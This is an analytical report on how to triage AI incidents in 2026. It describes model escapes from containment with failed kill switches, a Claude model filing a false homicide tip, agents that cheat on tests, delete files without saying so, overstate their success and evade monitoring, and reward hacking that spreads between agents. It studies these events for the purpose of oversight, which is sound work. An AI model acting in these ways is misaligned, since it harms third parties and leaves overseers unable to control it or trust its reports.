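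On September 20, 33 days after OpenAI announced those measures, one of its research models found a gap in the filtering that kept it off the internet and gained limited access. The kill switch failed too, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models until October 1. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, frontier training no longer has any live internet access, OpenAI's strongest models now continually test the containment, and a central system can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

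The least harmful of the incidents took a long time to come to light. On July 18, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 was doing an automated exercise that told it to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). It reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and sent the police a made-up tip. The model wrote that it had seen someone matching the description, though the page contained no description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but not submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

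The police department flagged the tip as spam and did not pass it on to investigators. Anthropic had no part in that safeguard. Anthropic told the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the tip, and the police called the delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic disclosed the tip on October 9 along with other cases, some of them on American government websites. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the cases into four kinds: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, getting around a restriction to reach paid or protected data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. Anthropic says the impact was minimal and the cases were much less severe than the intrusions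 it disclosed in July and September. It has switched off live internet access for all its internal tests until it is confident that its monitoring catches such behavior.

These are only the disclosed cases. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. If there had been 20,000 and none had led to a catastrophe, the upper limit on the forward rate would be about 1 in 6,700 by the 3/*n* rule. At that rate, about three catastrophes would be expected in the next 20,000 incidents. The limit also assumes that future incidents will be no more dangerous than past ones.

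### How often agents cheat in tests

Tests avoid the problem of the missing denominator because the tester knows how many runs there were. Several groups have measured reward hacking, in which an agent passes an automated check by cheating instead of doing the task. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

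Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that an agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one example, a user asked an agent to free up storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

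Gray Swan repeated each version of a scenario five times, so each model had at least 125 runs. With 125 runs, a cheating rate of 0.8% would be a single case, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 4.4%. The gap between the best and worst models is much too large to be due to chance, but small differences among the best models may be.

Cybersecurity tests give different figures. AISI used a language model to check the records of hacking tests for rule-breaking, and treats its results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some. *最新安全评估报告：GPT、Claude五款模型集体作弊* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives the institute's results for five OpenAI and Anthropic models. The worst was GPT-5.4, which tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 runs by 22 models on 23 hacking tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of successful runs when the instructions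 did not forbid it. An earlier audit by the American standards agency NIST found cheating in 0.3% of the logs from a similar set of tasks.

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real sessions in which people used agents to write software. An agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%.

| Who measured | What they counted | Share |
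|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | Test runs with cheating, by model | 0.8% to 62.8% |
| AISI | Hacking-test runs with attempted cheating, by model | 7.8% to 14.1% |
| Kouremetis | Successful hacking-test runs that involved cheating | 37.1% |
| NIST | All hacking-test logs | 0.3% |
| Zhang | Real coding sessions with severe overselling of success | About 2% |

The third and fourth rows differ by a factor of more than 100, partly because Kouremetis included only successes in the denominator and partly because some auditors looked harder than others. The wording of the task also affects the rate. In the same study, the share of runs with cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest instructions, although four models cheated more when told not to.

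The rate at which agents misbehave in tests is not a rate of harm, partly because test designers choose situations that tempt an agent more than most ordinary tasks do. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, though many people had feared that models would behave well only while someone was watching. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its behavior a lot.

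Most cheating also does no damage beyond a wrong score. An agent that searches the web for an answer and one that breaks into another company to get it each count as one case of cheating. The total number of cases depends as much on the number of runs as on the rate, so a model that cheats in 0.8% of runs will produce more cases than one that cheats in 62.8% if people run the first model more than about 80 times as often.

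### Which reference class fits?

Without a forward rate for AI, an analyst has to borrow one from another field, and those rates vary widely. A flaw in CISA's catalog test had about a 1 in 300 chance of being exploited within seven months, while a confrontation between states had a 1 in 18 chance of becoming a war.

Incidents inside AI companies look most like failures of engineered systems with barriers. A sandbox, a monitor, a kill switch and staff who can halt training serve as backups, like those in a nuclear reactor, so an analyst could score an incident by the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed. By that method, the September escape was serious because two safeguards failed at once. The false tip was not serious, because very little could have followed from it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, proposes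 a written, evidence-based safety argument before any major training run continues. It models this on aviation and nuclear power, but says that matching their rigor will be hard because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

The NRC can assign a failure probability to a pump because plants have run pumps for decades. Nobody has comparable data on kill switches for AI. If an engineer had put a kill switch's chance of failure at 1 in 100, with as much confidence as one failure in 100 tests would justify, the September failure should double that estimate to about 1 in 50. An engineer who was less confident in the same starting estimate should raise it much further.

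The safeguards may also not fail independently, because an agent trying to finish a task may try one route after another, which a stuck valve in a reactor can't do. Learning from failures is also a problem. NASA traced the fire that killed the Apollo 1 crew in 1967 to a probable cause, a worn wire near a leaking coolant line, because its engineers understood every part of the spacecraft. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI companies can't trace failures this way and instead retrain a model until the bad behavior becomes rare, without finding out what produced it.

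The case for treating AI incidents as outbreaks comes from experiments on groups of agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see one another's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. On new problems, 70% of agents that had earlier seen a cheat succeed cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

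Those last figures allow a rough estimate of R. If each cheating agent passes the habit to 44% of the agents that see its work, R is above 1 when more than about 2.3 fresh agents see that work. An agent that posts to a record shared by a large team could easily exceed that number. The real R could be higher or lower, because some agents in the networks had several cheating neighbors and some would have cheated anyway.

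Still, this kind of contagion spreads through a record that the company controls and can erase, which gives it more control than a health ministry has over Ebola. As far as the companies have disclosed, nothing in the 2026 incidents spread by itself from one organization to another. The CrowdStrike outage may be a closer parallel, since millions of copies of one model share the same faults and a company can update them all at once.

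The third candidate is conflict with an adversary, who looks for gaps and changes tactics when someone closes one. Kouremetis found a similar pattern, in which the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test's own infrastructure as the instructions against cheating grew stricter. The adversary class clearly fits people who use AI to do harm, and the rates from computer security apply to them as well as they do to other attackers.

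An escalation rate for attacks by people who want to do damage would probably overstate the risk from AI agents, as long as the agents are only trying to finish their tasks. NotPetya's creators wanted to destroy data, while the agents in the July intrusion were trying to get the answers to a test. AISI says that cheating doesn't show that a model intends to deceive as a person might.

Some people argue that no reference class fits because AI models keep changing. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's warning that the consequences of cheating could grow with capability even if models cheat no more often, since stronger models could find more harmful, harder-to-detect methods. In early December, Gray Swan's four newest reports covered models released within a single week in November, so a record of safe behavior soon describes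 a model that few people still use.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 1 incident in 100,000 would now escalate into a catastrophe, that this chance doubles every six months, and that the number of incidents grows by 50% a year. After two years, the chance per incident would be 1 in 6,250, there would be 2.25 times as many incidents, and the expected number of catastrophes per year would be 36 times as high. A record without catastrophes could therefore go out of date quickly. The long record of contained H5N1 infections could go out of date in the same way.

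This seems to me a good argument against borrowing another field's rate, and a weaker one against borrowing its methods.

 Analysts can still count which safeguards failed, how many other agents an incident reached and whether the agent changed tactics, whatever the model's capability.

### Would a catastrophe give warning?

Tens of thousands of incidents are already under investigation, so any future AI catastrophe will almost certainly have been preceded by similar incidents, and the backward rate will be close to 100%. As with the encounters near Washington, that would not show that the signs were useful. The dispute is over whether a sign will be clear and early enough to change what people do.

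*Will there be warning shots?*, written in August 2025, gives three reasons for doubt. The first is that the signs will initially appear in their least alarming form. An early escape attempt happens rarely and in an artificial test, so people explain it away. A slightly more competent attempt then seems familiar, as worsening O-ring damage did to NASA's managers.

The second reason is that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make clumsy mistakes beforehand. A visible disaster would therefore come from a weaker system, and people could draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies might argue that they should hurry to build better defenses. The third reason is that societies respond badly to shocks. COVID-19 drew the world's attention to pandemics, and experts still dispute whether it began with a laboratory leak, yet research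 that makes viruses more dangerous has continued largely unrestricted.

The supplement allows for exceptions, such as the American invasion of Iraq after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The invasion happened because some officials already wanted it and the attacks gave them an opportunity. On this view, a warning shot is useful mainly to people who already have a plan.

The case for expecting useful warnings is that models rarely become capable and reliable at the same time. Models good enough to attempt something dangerous will usually fail at it several times before one succeeds, and the failures leave traces in logs. The incidents of 2026 fit this account. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face were capable hackers but were still caught.

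Companies also reacted more strongly than the "collective shrug" that the supplement described in 2025. OpenAI paused training twice within about two months, and Anthropic cut off its tests from the internet. Axios quotes Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety nonprofit Fathom, as saying that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort not to release misaligned models. But the pauses lasted two weeks and 11 days, and the first did not prevent the September escape. The companies were also reacting to incidents that embarrassed them but did them little harm, so their reactions are weak evidence of how governments would respond to a disaster or whether a company would stop for a year.

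The two sides also disagree about what an absence of incidents would mean. Suppose you think a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and that a safe model would produce no alarming incidents. If testing would expose a dangerous model 80% of the time, a clean test should lower your estimate from 10% to about 2%. If testing would expose it only 20% of the time, because it is good at hiding, your estimate should fall only to about 8%.

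There is already some reason to doubt the higher figure. The Chinese report on AISI's tests says that models did not always admit to cheating when researchers asked, and that reading their written reasoning did not reveal every case. A model with a low cheating rate may behave better than its predecessors or be better at avoiding detection, and a test that relies on detecting cheating can't fully distinguish the two.

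## How should early AI incidents be triaged?

Companies and regulators have thousands of AI incidents on file but no reliable estimate of how often they escalate. They still have to decide which incidents to investigate first and when to take expensive steps such as halting a training run. Those decisions depend on the escalation rate, how large the loss could be, how much of it a response would prevent, and what the response would cost.

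### When a response is worth its cost

Responding to an incident is worthwhile when

chance of escalation × loss if it escalates × share of that loss averted > cost of the response

Suppose an incident has a 0.2% chance of growing into a $10 billion disaster, about the size of NotPetya, and switching off the affected feature would avert 30% of the loss on average. Switching it off would then avert an expected loss of $6 million (0.002 × $10 billion × 0.3), so it is worthwhile if it costs less than that.

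Anyone who follows this rule will usually seem to have overreacted. At a 0.2% chance of escalation, 499 of every 500 incidents would not have escalated even without a response. Responding to all 500 at $6 million each costs $3 billion, which equals the 30% of $10 billion that the responses save, so the policy breaks even.

The formula uses the average loss, which in a heavy-tailed field is far above the typical loss. If nine in ten escalations cost $1 billion each and the tenth costs $91 billion, the average is $10 billion. An analyst who used the typical $1 billion would justify spending only $600,000. The result also depends on whose loss is counted. A company that would pay for only a tenth of the damage has reason to spend only a tenth as much as society would want, which is one argument for reporting laws.

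The 0.2% chance is the least certain number. The response is worth $600,000 if the true chance is 0.02% and $60 million if it is 2%. In other fields, estimates of how often warning signs escalate varied by that much depending on how people counted, so a triage team should expect similar uncertainty.

An investigation can narrow the range, but it is worth paying for only if the result could change the decision. Suppose that 10 of every 11 incidents like this one have a 0.02% chance of escalating and the other has a 2% chance, so the average is still 0.2%. At $5 million per response, responding to all 11 without investigating would produce a net gain of $1 million per incident. If an investigation could identify the dangerous incident, responding only to that one would produce a net gain of $55 million, or $5 million per incident across all 11. Investigating is therefore worth up to $4 million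 per incident.

| Cost of the response | Best choice without investigating | Most that a perfect investigation is worth |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million | Respond | Nothing |
| $5 million | Respond | $4 million |
| $20 million | Don't respond | $3.6 million |
| $80 million | Don't respond | Nothing |

Real investigations are imperfect, but one that identified 80% of the dangerous incidents and wrongly flagged 10% of the others would still be worth $2.6 million when the response costs $5 million.

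Investigations also take time. If a response could avert 30% of the loss now but less than 8% after an investigation, it would be better to respond at once. A small, reversible step, such as disconnecting one system from the internet, can give investigators more time.

### A procedure for sorting incidents

The first check has to be quick because it covers every report. A reader could use a short checklist to see whether the AI system got past a safeguard, acted on anything outside its task, hid what it had done, helped someone make a weapon or caused an injury. If any answer is yes, the report would go to an analyst. A similar checklist screens out about 85% of the reports from American nuclear plants.

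Early triage should assume the worst when information is missing. Analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can assume the worst about how long a part was out of action and whether it would have worked, and if the risk is still below the threshold, they close the case. For urgent decisions, NRC staff also make a rough risk estimate within several days of an event to help decide how closely to inspect the plant. The full precursor analysis comes later, when they have better information.

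The analyst then grades the incident by how bad it could have been, as construction researchers do with high-energy near misses. For AI, that depends on what the system could reach, how capable it was and whether anyone could undo the damage. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes a leak at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Security researchers got into an exposed database in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, which work like passwords for software. The researchers did little harm, but a criminal with the tokens could have taken over a great many agents.

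Next, the analyst lists which safeguards failed and which held, and asks whether the failures had a common cause. If the same mistake disabled two safeguards, it may have weakened others that nobody has tested yet.

Incidents that are still spreading or that recur should get higher priority. A repeat after a supposed fix is evidence that the fix didn't work. Analysts should also group small incidents that share a cause. Gomez and colleagues report that, at the peak, users of the chatbot Grok were making about 6,700 nonconsensual sexualized images of people every hour. A reviewer grading each image separately would have rated none of them as severe.

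Every closed case needs a review date. Health agencies wait twice the longest incubation period before they declare an Ebola outbreak over. AI incidents have no known incubation period, but one of Anthropic's went unnoticed for about three months, and doubling that would put the review at about six months. The review should come sooner if a more capable model replaces the one involved.

### The September escape

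The OpenAI model escape of September 20, 2026, in which both an internet filter and the kill switch failed, is a good test of the procedure. It passes the first check because the model got past a safeguard.

The September escape could have done much more harm than it is known to have done, since the OpenAI models that escaped in July had broken into five organizations. Two safeguards, a filter and a kill switch, failed in September, but OpenAI detected the escape and could still stop the model's training. Investigators would need to find out whether the access was limited because another safeguard held or because the model didn't try to do more, and whether the filter and the kill switch failed for the same reason. There was no sign of spread between organizations, but this was OpenAI's second escape in about two months, and it came after the company had added new monitors.

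We have to invent numbers to get a rough score. Suppose that after an escape like this one there is a 1 in 10 chance that nobody notices in time, a 1 in 10 chance that the model then breaks into another company, and a 1 in 100 chance that the break-in grows into a $10 billion disaster. The chance of disaster is then 1 in 10,000, and the expected loss is $1 million.

The escape was over by the time OpenAI stopped its training, so a longer pause could not reduce that $1 million expected loss. It could only help by preventing later escapes through the same weaknesses. If 100 of these would otherwise happen in the next year, their expected loss is $100 million, and repairs that prevented 80% of them would be worth $80 million. On these numbers, an 11-day pause is justified if it costs less than that. If the last step had a 1 in 1,000 chance instead of 1 in 100, the repairs would be worth only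 $8 million.

So the incident deserves high priority, a short pause, a tested repair and a warning to other developers. OpenAI did pause, and it now tests its containment continually. Under the six-month rule, the case would come up for review around March 20, 2027.

The false tip to the Philadelphia police would rank much lower, because a small model that can fill in forms could not have done much damage. An analyst should still group it with the other cases in which Claude models acted on real websites, since repeated lapses of that kind are more worrying than one.

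### Warning levels and international triggers

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. It lists seven indicators that people may be losing control of an AI system, including deception, resistance to shutdown and unauthorized acquisition of resources. Warning levels run from 0 (no indicators anywhere) to 5 (control mechanisms have broken down and harm is widespread). Level 1 means the behavior has appeared only in research settings, and Level 3 means several incidents in real use show a consistent pattern.

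These levels describe the overall state of AI risk better than they rank incidents. The September escape happened in a research setting, which suggests Level 1, but a failed kill switch is closer to Level 5. Companies often test their most capable models before release, so ranking research incidents as the mildest could underrate the most dangerous ones. Agents have evaded monitoring in real coding sessions, so the overall level is probably already 3 or higher, and it would stay there whether the next incident was trivial or serious.

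The institute also argues that even a 5% chance of the worst case should compel governments to treat loss of control as a security priority. By the cost rule, a 5% chance of a $10 billion loss justifies spending $150 million on a response that would avert 30% of the loss. A 0.2% chance of a loss 25 times as large justifies spending the same amount, so governments should not treat 5% as the minimum probability for acting.

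Gomez and colleagues propose eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response. Some incidents would trigger one immediately, before anyone confirms harm:

- an AI system helps someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- someone copies a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of the company
- a developer loses control of a model

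The WHO similarly requires governments to report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues argue that the early trigger is justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the cause and the resulting harm.

For other incidents, reviewers check whether AI was a cause, whether the incident belongs to a pattern, how severe the harm was and whether it crossed borders. Near misses that expose a weakness elsewhere lead to an alert. When the researchers tried the criteria on ten incidents, five warranted escalation, two warranted an alert and three warranted no international response.

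The test can't show how accurate the criteria are, because nobody knows which of the ten should have led to an international response. Some results also depended on judgment. The Grok images passed the severity test as a group, although the paper says they did not reach the required level in any single category of harm on its numerical scale. One of the three discarded cases was an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, in which investigators had not confirmed that AI played a part. The procedure above would have kept this case open until someone checked whether it had.

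### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law, developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them, and this results in death or injury
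- a catastrophic risk leads to harm, where catastrophic means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

Only the last category doesn't require harm. An analysis for the California Legislature lists an amendment that limited certain categories to incidents that cause harm.

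Based on the public facts, OpenAI probably had no duty under SB 53 to report the September escape. Nobody has reported an injury from it, and a model that finds a gap in a filter hasn't necessarily deceived anyone. The July intrusions also caused no reported injuries. A law with these thresholds will collect reports of disasters but few reports of the warning signs that come before them.

The $1 billion threshold also excludes most large losses. If losses from AI incidents had the same tail as the number of records stolen in data breaches (α of about 0.7), five times as many incidents would reach $100 million as would reach $1 billion. The EU's rules for IT incidents at financial firms use much lower thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients or losses above €100,000. These firms must also combine incidents that share a cause, while SB 53 counts only single incidents.

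The EU's AI Act has two reporting duties. Article 73 requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as those used to screen job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). Article 55 covers general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes its requirement to report "without undue delay". Gomez and colleagues write that the Act's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm in most cases. The exception is a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, which developers would struggle to detect in their own data.

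| Duty to report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, in the 2024 text | Rules for high-risk systems postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
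| AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | Applies since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |

The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October, is the source for the Act's dates. The EU postponed the high-risk rules partly because technical standards companies need were late. Until those rules apply, Article 73 will probably have little practical effect.

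California may widen its definition. On September 18, two days before the OpenAI escape, Governor Gavin Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), asking officials how the law could cover recent loss-of-control incidents. In November the officials recommended wider reporting and giving the state power to order a model's immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

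Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). But California bills usually take effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators vote to make them urgent, so a law passed in 2027 without that vote would start in 2028 (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). Moses also expects federal resistance because a Justice Department task force is targeting the state's AI laws.

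Even a wider definition would leave a gap, because SB 53's deadline starts on the day a developer discovers an incident. A company that takes three months to notice an intrusion can report it two weeks after noticing it and still comply.

### Too many alarms

Wider reporting would bring in more false alarms, and people who see too many start to ignore them, as Target's staff did in 2013. Suppose a company gets 10,000 reports a month, 10 of which could become serious. A checklist that passes 90% of the serious reports and 10% of the harmless ones would send analysts 9 serious reports and 999 harmless ones. A stricter checklist that passes only 1% of the harmless reports might send them just 7 serious reports and about 100 harmless ones.

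Adding a second quick check works better than making the first one stricter. If the second check is as accurate as the first and makes different mistakes, 8 serious cases and 100 others remain. Analysts would have about the same workload as with the strict checklist but miss fewer serious cases.

Someone should also check a random sample of the discarded reports. If 300 of them contain nothing serious, the 3/*n* rule implies, with 95% confidence, that at most about 1% of the discarded reports are serious. That could still be 90 serious reports among 9,000, so an occasional sample can reveal that a screen is failing badly, but finding nothing serious doesn't show that it works well.

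Some harms happen continuously, which makes it hard to design an alarm for them. OpenAI reported that about 0.07% of its weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Gomez and colleagues point out that an alarm for this harm would either sound constantly, and so become meaningless, or never sound. They suggest an alarm for unusual changes in the rate, as banks do when they monitor fraud losses.

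That would work for common harms but not for rare ones. If a company has an average of four escapes a month, chance alone will produce eight or more about one month in 20, so even a doubling would be weak evidence of change. A company that keeps resetting its baseline could also come to accept a slow rise as normal, as NASA did with damage to the O-rings.

### Why companies might hide incidents

AI developers are often the only people who can see an incident early, and Gomez and colleagues note that developers have the least incentive to report it. Suppose publicity would cost a company $10 million, and a hidden incident has a 30% chance of becoming public. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so hiding the incident costs 0.3 × $11 million, or $3.3 million on average. Reporting it publicly costs $10 million. If the company can report confidentially for $200,000 in staff time,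 reporting costs much less than hiding.

On these numbers, confidentiality does more than the fine to encourage reporting. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, and the European Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal. But other companies may not learn about a danger they share, just as TWA did not receive United's warning about the approach to Dulles Airport. California's emergency services office must publish anonymized totals from January 1, 2027, but the first report could be nearly empty because the law covers so few incidents.

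Members of the public can also report incidents through a state website, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Outside reports are important because developers can't see every incident. Gomez and Machado write in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* that some influence campaigns that used AI left no trace in any developer's systems, and intelligence agencies and journalists had to find them.

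### Overreaction and inaction

Responding to a warning sign can itself cause harm. In 1976, swine flu killed a soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. It stopped the vaccinations in December after some recipients developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the program for the government, criticized officials for combining the decision to make the vaccine with the decision to give it to everyone. Officials could have made the vaccine, then waited to see whether the virus spread before deciding whether to use it.

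AI policy has the same timing problem. Acting early can lock in rules that don't work, while waiting leaves people exposed, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026). A review date helps because it forces someone to decide whether to continue a measure. Reversible steps help too, since a company that disconnects a system can reconnect it within an hour but can't recover stolen weights.

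People can also use a low escalation rate as an excuse for doing nothing. If 20,000 AI incidents have led to no catastrophe, the less cautious formula by Quigley and colleagues gives each incident a 1 in 50,000 chance of leading to one. If a catastrophe would cost $10 billion and responses would avert 30% of the loss, that chance still justifies spending an average of $60,000 per incident, or $1.2 billion for all 20,000. Most of the money should go to the few incidents in which several safeguards failed.

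Multiplying a tiny guessed probability by an enormous loss is a poor way to decide how much to spend on an incident. A one in a million chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe would justify a $30 million response, while a one in a billion chance would justify only $30,000. No incident record is long enough to show which probability is closer to the truth. A triage team can check which safeguards failed, even when it can only guess the probability of catastrophe.
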